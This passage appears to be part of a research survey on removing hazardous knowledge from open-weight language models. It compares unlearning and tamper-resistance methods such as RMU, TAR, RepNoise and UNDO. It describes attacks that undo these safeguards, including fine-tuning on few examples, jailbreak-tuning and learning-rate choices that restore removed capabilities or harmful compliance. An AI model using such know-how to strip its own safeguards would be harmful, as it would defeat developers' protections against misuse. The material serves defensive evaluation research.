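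Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient difference, and training on incorrect answers. Besides the years, they used MMLU questions, grouped so that the subjects in $T$ had little in common with those in $V$, and WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. Many WMDP questions overlap, which would let a model learn answers in $V$ from $T$, so they filtered the 3,260 questions in those subjects down to 785, with 628 in $T$ and 157 in $V$. They used plain text for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, and they limited the loss of other abilities to 5%.

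On all three datasets, retraining the unlearned model on $T$ brought its accuracy on the held-out facts to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. This percentage differs from the recovery share, which subtracts the accuracy that remained after unlearning from both scores. For example, if the original model scores 80% and the unlearned model 30%, recovering to 88% of the original level means scoring 70.4%, which is a recovery share of 40.4 / 50 = 0.81. In the same example, a model that guessed among four options would score 25%, or 31% of the original level.

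On the years dataset, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU, an unlearning method, until accuracy on the material it was supposed to keep had dropped to 25%, but retraining still recovered much of the unlearned material. So the need to protect other abilities can't be the only reason the knowledge survived.

They also checked that the test can find knowledge known to be present. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of them by training only the second half, so the stored facts could not have changed. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

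The exception was an experiment in which Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning, then applied unlearning without freezing any layers. After gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, accuracy on held-out birthdays stayed below 35%, even with retraining. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods seem to have removed most of the information, but RMU did not. The first version of the paper reported recovery in this experiment for all methods, but a reviewer's question then led them to find duplicate names in the data.

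Some researchers suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is more superficial than knowledge from a model's main training, and so easier to erase, though they had only one dataset of fine-tuned knowledge. If they are right, studies that plant facts and then remove them, such as *LACUNA*, may make unlearning look more reliable than it would be for real hazardous knowledge.

A reader of Roger's post about the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, objected that fast recovery might not show that the information had stayed in the model. Removing everything about Harry Potter, for example, might leave a hole of just the right shape, so that a little Harry Potter text would restore the rest. Roger replied that an attacker could also exploit a hole that turns back into knowledge so easily. The objection is also weaker against this test than against relearning speed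 in general, because if the shape of the hole determines the answers to held-out questions, the weights still carry information about those answers in some form.

In this test, a hidden fact could look like a removed one if the method hid every fact by a separate mechanism, because retraining on some facts might then not release the others. The test also doesn't suit skills such as writing code, which can't be split into independent halves because practice on one programming problem helps with the next.

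### Removing a programming skill

Proud and Fram did test a skill, programming in Perl, as well as knowledge of geography, invented facts about film directors, and topics such as Harry Potter. They chose these as harmless stand-ins for hazardous material. They used public models with between 67 million and 8 billion parameters, mainly Qwen3-8B. They scored Perl by running the model's programs against unit tests, so plausible-looking code that didn't work got no credit.

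Proud and Fram's factual experiments agree with the earlier tests of question format. When RMU edited a late layer, the models ranked the right completion first for only 47% to 60% of geography facts. When the same models were asked to judge each candidate answer with yes or no, they gave the right answer the highest probability of "yes" for every fact. However, all 24 RMU settings in this experiment damaged other abilities more than Proud and Fram allowed.

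Perl was harder to remove cleanly. In one run, RMU was applied to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, and the model was tested often on 33 problems. It succeeded on 93.9% of attempts before the edit. Its success rate declined slowly for more than 300 training steps, then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% between steps 367 and 373. A developer who tested every 50 steps would see the model go from fairly good at Perl to having almost lost it between one test and the next, with no chance to stop in between.

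The probability of correct answers during training didn't reliably indicate how much ability a model had lost. At about the same fall in average log probability, models treated with representation noising had lost 76% to 93% of their ability to write working Perl, while models treated with NPO had lost 8% to 15%.

Proud and Fram then compared edits to different numbers of layers, with five runs each. They counted a run as stopping cleanly if Perl performance fell by at least 56% while Python, Bash and general text stayed within their limits. All 5 runs that edited only layer 6 stopped cleanly. At most 2 of 5 did so with sets of 3, 9, 18 or 36 layers, or with random sets of three. When they tried to stop all-layer edits during training, 3 of 5 runs damaged Bash before reaching the Perl target. Five further runs with Bash added to the retain set all did the same.

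Fine-tuning on eight examples restored at least half of the lost Perl performance in all five clean edits, the ones that had spared Python and Bash. For a model that had dropped from solving 94% of attempts to 41%, regaining half would mean solving about 68%.

Eight examples are unlikely to teach a model Perl from nothing, which suggests its Perl ability was suppressed. But the model could still write Python and Bash, and a programmer who knows those languages can pick up some Perl quickly. The right comparison for measuring how much of the recovery was new learning would be a model that could write Python but had never been trained on Perl.

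The comparison of layers has weaknesses too. Proud and Fram chose both the stopping points for Perl, which they took from saved copies of the models, and the single-layer edit in hindsight. Changing the number of layers also changed which layers they edited and how strong the edit was. They saw the sudden collapse in one closely monitored run, although representation noising also produced sharp falls in every repeat.

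### Saving the weights at lower precision

Training usually keeps each weight as a 32-bit number, but developers often release models in bf16, a 16-bit format. Rounding to bf16 erases small enough changes to a weight, as 4-bit rounding does, but the threshold is much lower, at roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of the weight.

In early Perl experiments with gradient ascent and SimNPO, the drop in the probability of correct answers was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit models than in the models in training. A developer who measured only the version in training would have overestimated how much capability had been removed. A follow-up across four methods was inconclusive, partly because one of the edits had almost no effect even before the model was saved.

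Rounding can also weaken an attack. Proud and Fram attacked a model that had lost Perl, using 20 combinations of learning rate and number of examples. With eight examples and the lowest rate, 10⁻⁶, rounding to 16 bits erased 82% of the recovery achieved at full precision. At rates of 10⁻⁵ and above, successful attacks kept nearly all of their gains. Rounding is not a defence, because an attacker can raise the learning rate or run the model at full precision.

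The number of weight changes lost doesn't predict the effect on behaviour either. In another experiment, Proud and Fram fine-tuned models to stop refusing harmful requests. Saving the models in bf16 erased 37% to 41% of the weight changes but changed the number of harmful replies by at most eight out of 200.

### Four attempts to locate the knowledge first

If broad edits collapse the model and further training undoes gentle ones, finding the right weights before editing might avoid both problems. Proud and Fram tried four methods.

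| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter decomposition trained to find deletable parts | 34 facts in a 67-million-parameter model, six settings | Weak edits left the facts in place, and stronger ones damaged related facts or general text |
| Targeted parameter decomposition | Film-director facts in Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy fell from 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.70 before related facts suffered |
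| PISCES, which edits autoencoder features in the weights | Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland in Gemma-2-2B | Resisted relearning better than RMU, but so did several edits to random features |
| Resetting the vectors of names | 27 facts in a 67-million-parameter model | Recall fell to 0.06, and vectors from a similar model restored it to between 0.77 and 0.82 |

Only the first is a plain failure. Targeted decomposition selected parts more specific to the facts than random parts. But an untargeted RMU edit lowered accuracy by about 0.70, though Proud and Fram didn't check its side effects at that depth.

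The PISCES result is the most interesting, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues had also found that PISCES resisted relearning better than RMU. The results with random features raise the possibility that the form of the edit makes it harder to undo, wherever a developer applies it. But the random edits had removed less to begin with, and the controls were incomplete, so the experiment can't show whether the form of the edit is responsible.

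The last test is hard to interpret for a different reason. The transplanted vectors supplied facts themselves, raising recall from 0.03 to 0.60 even in a reference model trained on text without the relevant names, so much of the apparent recovery may have been new information. Deeb and Roger's held-out facts avoid this ambiguity.

Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". Their experiments support this for the methods they tried, but they tested harmless tasks instead of real weapons work, and models of up to 8 billion parameters instead of frontier models. Their attacks also had limited budgets.

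Their employer, Reflection, is a model developer that released Beam's weights on 16 October 2026, as Marshall (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. The negative findings are inconvenient for a company that publishes weights. The paper also states that open models are not yet capable enough for this kind of removal to be critical. The company's interest matters more for that statement, and none of the experiments bears on it.

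### Claimed and independently tested resistance

The result of a relearning test can depend on how hard the attacker tries. For example, a defence may survive only because the attacker chose a poor learning rate. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a common set of attacks to make such tests comparable. It measures whether models still refuse harmful requests after tampering (changes to their weights or activations), not whether removed knowledge returns. The results are still relevant because unlearning has to withstand the same attacks.

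They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had defences added by other researchers. The nine kinds of tampering fall into four groups:

- Two kinds of fine-tuning on harmless data, one changing all the weights and one training small adapters.
- The same two kinds on harmful data, plus harmful fine-tuning in other languages.
- Three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training examples with the tricks that jailbreak prompts use.
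- An attack on the model's internal representations, which leaves the weights alone.

Hossain and colleagues used an automated search to try 40 settings for each pair of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, some attacks produced models that complied with everything but had lost most of their ability. For example, full fine-tuning could lower Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

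Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. One type of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain fine-tuning on harmful data. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made the models more willing to help with harmful requests.

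The added defences made little difference. The worst-case score was 0.88 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.87 for a version with an extension of circuit breakers. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Smaller trials on two larger models gave no evidence that size helps. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families under the same type of attack.

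Defences against harmful fine-tuning tend to do much worse in independent tests than their developers report. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that papers introducing a defence often report that it resists fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers ran tests, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps.

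The gap looks somewhat larger than it is because examples and steps are different units. If each step used 16 examples, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples, which would overlap with the lower claims but not with the claims of tens of thousands.

One reason for the gap is that developers mostly test the attacks they had in mind. In a small example, Proud and Fram trained models to refuse even while the refusal directions were switched off. When a later attack ablated such directions, these models still refused at least 89% of the time, while ordinarily trained models stopped refusing altogether. But fine-tuning removed the refusals from both kinds of model by the first check, after eight steps.

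Casper and colleagues also question how much protection a model gains from withstanding a large number of training steps. Even against models that withstand thousands of steps, such as those trained on filtered data, an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Getting suitable training data may be harder, but they say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that would be.

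## Attempts to make removal withstand retraining

Ordinary unlearning optimises the model as the developer leaves it. Several research groups have instead looked for weights that stay safe after someone else trains them further. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) gave an early statement of the idea in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposing that a model should be so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would do better to start from scratch.

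They measured what an attacker gains from a model with weights $\theta$ as

$$\mathcal{E}_n = \max_{f \in F} M(f(\theta, D_n)) - \max_{f \in F} M(f(\theta_{\text{random}}, D_n))$$

Here $D_n$ is a set of $n$ examples of the harmful task, $F$ is the set of training procedures the attacker has the resources to run, and $M$ is performance on the task after training. Suppose that training on 100 examples gives 85% accuracy when starting from the released weights and 60% when starting from random ones. The attacker then gains 25 percentage points by using the released model, and the developer wants this gain to be zero or less.

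Henderson and colleagues trained BERT-tiny, a very small language model, on short biographies so that it would identify a person's profession but be useless for identifying gender. During training they repeatedly simulated an attack by fine-tuning the model to identify gender, then adjusted the starting weights to make this fine-tuning less effective. When they simulated 16 steps of fine-tuning, attackers who trained for up to 1,000 steps did about as well as if they had started from random weights. When they simulated no steps, the defence had no visible effect once the attacker had fine-tuned the model.

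### TAR: simulating the attack during training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They called the method TAR, for tampering attack resistance. They assumed an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them freely, but who won't spend a significant fraction of the compute used to train the model.

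TAR begins with ordinary unlearning, which turns the activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, a different one for each token in the vocabulary. Then come 750 rounds of adversarial training. Each round has an inner loop, which plays the attacker, and an outer loop, which plays the developer:

1. In the inner loop, fine-tune the current model for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text.
2. At intervals along the way, test the attacked weights on a separate batch of hazardous text and compute a loss that is high if the attack is working.
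3. In the outer loop, return to the weights from before the attack and update them to reduce that loss, while a retain term protects other abilities.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the loss from the second step and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Working out exactly how a change in the starting weights would alter the result of 64 training steps is expensive, so TAR uses a shortcut. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. Suppose a weight starts at 1, the attack moves it to 3, and the gradient there is 2. With a step size of 0.1, the outer loop lowers the starting weight to 0.8, on the assumption that the next attack will again add about 2.

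The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's prediction error, the model learned to make the error enormous for the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. Training the attacked model to spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens worked better, and eventually held the attack back at every step of the inner loop.

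They then ran 26 attacks of 500 steps each on the biology version, varying the data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. The MMLU column leaves out subjects related to the target.

| Model | WMDP biology before attack | Average after attack | MMLU before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

The results for chemistry and cybersecurity were similar, with average scores of 27.1% and 28.6% after 24 attacks each. Across the three domains, TAR lowered MMLU scores by an average of 10.6 points. A lower $\lambda$ reduced this loss. In biology, the MMLU score was then 62.5%, but the average score after attack rose to 39.9%.

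An average across attacks can overstate how well a defence works, because an attacker needs only one method that succeeds. The average would also be 35.2% if 22 attacks left the score at 30% and the other four restored it to 64%. Tamirisa and colleagues report uneven resistance to attacks that train small adapters and to some learning rates unlike those in the inner loop.

An earlier version of TAR also failed against attacks that combined training on harmless text with training on hazardous text, which raised the biology score to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the inner loop, the score fell to 29.7%. Developers can therefore patch a weakness, but only before release and after thinking of the attack.

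When TAR successfully resists an attack, the attacked model also loses its general ability, so an honest user whose training data happens to include hazardous biology could end up with a broken model. Training on economics texts did not cause this problem, and it raised economics scores by five points and the WMDP biology score by only two.

### An outside check on TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested TAR independently in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In a revised version of their own paper, Tamirisa and colleagues describe two problems that this work exposed.

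TAR's resistance to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning depended on the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a fault in a software library, which had replaced their random seeds with a default one. As a result, their test attacks had used only data orders that had already appeared in TAR's training. After fixing the fault, they repeated a 1,000-step attack with five different orders. The defence held for the first 500 steps in every run, but results varied after that.

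The second problem was that certain inputs could bypass the safeguard without any fine-tuning. The retain set contained a significant amount of forget-set material, so the training had presumably preserved some of what it was supposed to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and retrained the models, and the weakness disappeared.

Neither problem shows that the basic idea is wrong, and the figures above come from the corrected models. But an attacker who fails with one ordering of the data can easily try ten more and keep the best result.

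### Representation noising

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, don't simulate an attack. They try to leave the attacker with nothing useful to build on. Their method, RepNoise, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}$ are the model's prediction errors on harmless and harmful text, so the minus sign makes the model worse at predicting harmful text. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}}$ measures how much the activations on harmful text differ from random noise at each layer, whereas RMU targets only one layer. If the activations had the same distribution as the noise whatever the text, they would contain no information about the text.

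The noise term is there because raising the prediction error mostly changes the last layers. The earlier layers still represent harmful text much as before, and fine-tuning can reconnect them to the output.

Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat by fine-tuning it on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates. They scored the harmfulness of its replies from 0 to 1. After training on all 10,000 examples, the undefended model scored between 0.72 and 0.74, while the model defended with RepNoise scored 0.12 or 0.13. When RepNoise was used without its noise term, the model scored 0.70 or more. RepNoise lowered MMLU accuracy by only one point, and the model could still learn harmless tasks as well as before.

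To test whether the defence had to change the early layers, they applied RepNoise again with some layers frozen. These are the harmfulness scores after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples at the lowest learning rate.

| Frozen during the defence | Harmfulness after attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 |
| Layers 0–10 | 0.73 |
| Layers 10–20 | 0.55 |
| Layers 20–31 | 0.13 |
| Last layer only | 0.67 |

The first four rows fit the idea that a deep defence lasts longer, but the last row doesn't, since freezing one layer at the end did far more harm than freezing the whole final third of the network. Depth probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation.

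Rosati and colleagues found that higher learning rates and more data could defeat RepNoise, as could harmful questions from a somewhat different dataset. The last weakness is serious because a developer can't expect an attacker to use the same data. After Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a RepNoise model on 541 harmful conversations, jailbreaks succeeded 74.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary model with refusal training. The comparison is rough because the two models came from different generations of Llama, but it shows no sign of protection. All these tests measured harmful or toxic replies, which a model can produce without specialised knowledge.

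### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Fine-tuning on a few examples changes a model's weights only slightly. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, therefore looked for weights where no small change brings the capability back. They adapted sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that other researchers had developed to help models cope with new data:

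$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ is low when the model has forgotten, $\delta$ is a change to the weights, and $\rho$ is the maximum size of that change. Suppose one set of weights has a forget loss of 1.0, but changes within $\rho$ can raise it to 3.0. Another set has a loss of 1.2, which such changes can raise only to 1.4. Ordinary unlearning would favor the first set because its loss is lower before any change, while sharpness-aware unlearning would favor the second because its highest loss within $\rho$ is lower.

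Finding the worst $\delta$ exactly would take too long, but for small changes the gradient gives a good approximation:

$$\delta^* = \rho\, \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)}{\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\|}$$

At each training step, the method moves the weights by $\delta^*$, computes the forget gradient at that point, and applies it to the weights from before the move. This adds one gradient calculation per step, far fewer than TAR's 64-step attacks require.

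Fan and colleagues added the technique to NPO. They then fine-tuned the unlearned Zephyr-7B on a few texts from the forget set. The middle columns give WMDP biology scores.

| Method | Before attack | 20 texts, once | 20 texts, three times | 60 texts, once | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| NPO, sharpness-aware | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% | 42% |

The technique clearly slows relearning, but retraining on 60 texts still brought the score back to 55%, about three quarters of the way to the 64.4% that Łucki and colleagues measured for the original model. General ability also fell, mostly because of NPO itself. The sharpness-aware version of RMU kept MMLU accuracy at about 57% but resisted relearning less well. Fan and colleagues think this is because RMU edits only three layers, while an attacker can retrain every layer.

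An attacker need not stay within distance $\rho$, and the developer can't simply make $\rho$ larger. Fan and colleagues set it to 0.01 and found that 0.1 interfered with the unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* later reported that the technique's benefits were inconsistent and that it often reduced general ability.

### Unlearning in the minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also proposes an explanation for fast relearning that agrees with the reasoning behind RepSelect. On this account, ordinary unlearning mainly changes the strongest principal components of the activations, which retraining quickly restores. Changes along the many minor components are more likely to survive, but ordinary unlearning makes few of them.

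To test this, the researchers recorded activations in Llama-3.1-8B before unlearning ($h_o$), after it ($h_u$) and after retraining ($h_r$). For each component $v_k$ they computed

$$\text{recovery}_k = \frac{(h_u - h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o)\cdot v_k}$$

If unlearning moves an activation from 10 to 2 along some component, and retraining moves it back to 9, the recovery is 7/8, or 0.875. Recovery was often above 0.9 for the strongest components and substantially lower for minor ones. The pattern held for several unlearning methods.

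A simplified mathematical model, which treats the network as roughly linear, predicts the same thing. After $T$ steps of retraining,

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the component and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time the strong one has recovered 95% of its original value, the weak one has recovered 3%. Intuitively, the strong components are common to most texts on a topic, so every example the attacker uses pushes them back in the same direction. The formula also implies that 100 times as many steps would restore the weak component just as fully. The researchers argue separately that this wouldn't happen in practice, because the attacker's examples pull minor components in different directions.

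Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the mean and the strongest components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. Like Deeb and Roger, they tested it by retraining on 80% of a set of facts and measuring accuracy on the rest. The table gives cybersecurity scores, which started at 57.6%. "MLP breaking" is the modified circuit-breaker loss that Sondej and Yang used with CIR.

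| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU (originally 65.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

MCU hardly helped RMU. Most of the improvement in the lower half of the table comes from CIR, and MCU lowers the final score by another 5.6 points. CIR also removes strong components, but from the weight updates instead of the loss. Its success therefore supports the general claim, even if it makes MCU look less important.

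A control experiment gives more direct support. When the researchers removed 32 weaker components or 32 random directions instead of the 32 strongest components, the scores after retraining were 36.9% and 37.6% respectively, about the same as with CIR alone. However, the differences are small. Deeb and Roger's held-out set had only 157 questions for biology and cybersecurity together, so 5.6 points on one subject amounts to fewer than nine questions.

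### Distilling an unlearned model

The remaining approach is to abandon most of the old weights. It uses distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's next-token probabilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues trained two students to imitate a clean teacher, one starting from its old weights and the other from random weights. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the teacher. The first still relearned the unwanted capability within a few steps, while the second relearned it about as slowly as the teacher did. The hidden capability must therefore have come from the first student's old weights.

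A developer has no clean teacher, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model instead. Starting the student from random weights is expensive, and they developed a cheaper version called UNDO:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the original model.
2. Make a copy and damage all of its weights.
3. Train the copy to match the undamaged model's outputs, until it has regained at least 95% of that model's performance on the retain set or has gone through the training data once.

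The damage in the second step follows

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ determines how much of the old weights to discard. With $\alpha$ = 0.6 and $\beta$ = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.3 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.218. Raising $\alpha$ made the model harder to retrain but also lengthened the repair.

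The main tests used small models. One tried to remove Korean from a model with 100 million parameters that had learned English and Korean. Another tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Lee and colleagues attacked each model with 500 steps of retraining at several learning rates and scored it by the most successful attack. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document. RepNoise and sharpness-aware unlearning lost much of their effect under the same attacks.

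How well the student resists relearning depends on the quality of the teacher. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the forbidden problems and only 62% on the permitted ones, and its student resisted relearning less well than other students did. A teacher whose outputs still reveal some of the knowledge may pass it on.

For a large model, 60% to 80% of the cost of retraining is a lot of money. But many companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. They could gain the added resistance to retraining at little extra cost by applying unlearning to the large model before distilling it.

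The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, shrinking the weights by a quarter and repairing the model with text equal to 0.015% of its original training data. The resulting model relearned WMDP material more slowly but scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the repair was too short. That is plausible, but these results don't show how UNDO would perform at full strength on a model that knows real virology.

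### How the tests compare

The table gives the longest attack after which each method still showed a clear benefit in its developers' own tests.

| Method | Assumed attacker | Longest attack survived | Who ran the tests | Cost in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Fine-tunes much as in the simulated attacks | 500 steps reliably, 1,000 with some data orders | Developers; Qi and colleagues found the variation at 1,000 steps | 10.6 points on MMLU |
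| RepNoise | Trains on harmful data similar to the developer's | 10,000 examples | Developers; it failed in tests by Tamirisa and colleagues | 1 point on MMLU |
| Sharpness-aware NPO | Makes small changes to the weights | 20 texts, three times; partial benefit with 60 texts | Developers; results were weaker in two later studies | 2 points on MMLU beyond NPO's own cost |
| MCU with CIR | Trains on related facts for a limited time | 80% of the facts, tested on the rest | Developers | About 1 point or less on MMLU |
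| UNDO | Fine-tunes on the forget set | 500 steps, on small models | Developers | 4.88% on MMLU for Gemma-2-2B |

Results were mostly worse when groups other than the developers ran the tests, as Casper and colleagues noted of such defences in general. Some of those groups were presenting rival methods and had little reason to find the best settings for a competitor's, so the defences' actual performance may lie between the two sets of results. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that defences built to withstand fine-tuning, including TAR, failed against simpler methods, although the paper tested refusals and not removed knowledge.

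Data filtering has still been shown to withstand much more retraining than these methods. The 500-step attacks on TAR mostly used 64 examples per step, or 32,000 in all. At 256 tokens each, the limit that Tamirisa and colleagues used for some of their biology data, that comes to about 8 million tokens. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million tokens. UNDO matched filtering on small models, but Lee and colleagues stopped their attacks after 500 steps, while the *Deep Ignorance* attacks ran for 10,000.

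## Knowledge shared between harmful and harmless uses

Even if nobody could reverse a removal, it would still be hard for the developer to choose what to remove when a dangerous capability uses the same knowledge as medicine or software engineering. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning is much better suited to deleting particular data, such as someone's private details, than to controlling capabilities. They don't expect better methods to solve the problem completely.

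### The recombination argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities consist largely of knowledge that also has harmless uses.
2. A capable model can recombine the knowledge it keeps and so rebuild what the developer removed.
3. The only way to prevent this is to remove the harmless knowledge too, or to weaken the model's reasoning.

If all three are true, either the dangerous capability survives or useful abilities go with it.

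*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with animals. Suppose a model has learned six properties: has ears, has eyes, has a tail, is big, is striped, and gallops. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the model retains every property that defines one, so a user can describe a tiger in the prompt and the model can reason about it. Removing "striped" would make this harder, but the model would then get zebras wrong.

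We can write the condition for selective removal more exactly. Let $H$ be the knowledge that a harmful task needs, $B$ the knowledge that the developer wants to keep, and $\mathrm{Cl}(B)$ everything the model can work out from $B$. Selective removal is possible only if

$$H \not\subseteq \mathrm{Cl}(B)$$

which means that the harmful task needs at least one thing the model can't work out from what it keeps. Describing a tiger fails this condition, because cats and zebras between them use all the same properties. Giving the tiger's Latin name meets it, because nothing about cats or zebras implies the words *Panthera tigris*. If there are several ways to do the harmful task, the condition has to hold for each of them.

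### How much the knowledge overlaps

Li and colleagues distinguish general biology, such as the role of mitochondria, from expert virology and from instructions for making a weapon. WMDP tests expert virology, on the theory that a model without that knowledge can't get from general biology to a weapon. But expert virology is also where harmful and harmless uses overlap most. Roland and colleagues note that manufacturing vaccines and developing biological weapons require overlapping knowledge. Li and colleagues included research on viral vectors in WMDP even though they knew it has significant benefits for gene therapy, because they thought that widespread public access to it was unlikely to be of much value and could do harm.

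The first premise is weaker for biology as a whole. RMU reduced performance on virology much more than on college biology. Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine and kept biology, but they counted virology as medicine, so their result doesn't show that the hazardous part of virology can be separated from the rest.

### Whether models can rebuild what they have lost

Barez and colleagues warn that a model might reconstruct a chemical synthesis from the knowledge it retains, or find a different route that is harder to detect. They present no experiment in which this happened.

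Tests with indirect questions are also not good evidence that a model can work out a removed fact from its other knowledge. In one example from *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, the forgotten fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and the model is asked on which continent he held citizenship. A correct answer suggests that the model still has the fact, not that it worked the fact out. Indirect questions also didn't always reveal more remaining knowledge than direct ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU reduced accuracy by 22% of its original level on direct questions, 11% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence, and 88% on questions that combine several conditions.

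A better test is to remove something that a person once had to invent. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. For each one, they trained a model to stop revealing the algorithm, with an AI judge that rewarded readable answers without the target knowledge. They then gave the model programming problems with time limits suited to the missing algorithm. The model could run code, and a copy of it commented on its failed attempts. The table gives the average success rate over the 20 algorithms.

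| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Without hints, at least one model recovered each of 11 algorithms, but no model recovered any of the other nine in 384 attempts at each. The models recovered the simplest ideas most easily. For example, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's answers to the direct questions contained nothing about Kadane's algorithm, which finds the stretch of a list with the largest sum, but the model still solved the problem in 96% of attempts. No model rediscovered Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices until it had a step-by-step hint.

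Some of the successes may have come from memory, since the unlearning was imperfect. Qwen3-4B-Thinking still produced Dijkstra's algorithm in response to 28% of direct questions. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the recovery rate as a rough upper limit on what these models can invent. But the models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may do much better. The second premise seems to hold for simple ideas even in small models, but for harder ideas it probably depends on the strength of the model.

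### Whether useful abilities have to go

A developer could try to keep all the harmless knowledge and train the model not to combine it in one particular way, but this would only suppress the dangerous capability, and further training could presumably restore it.

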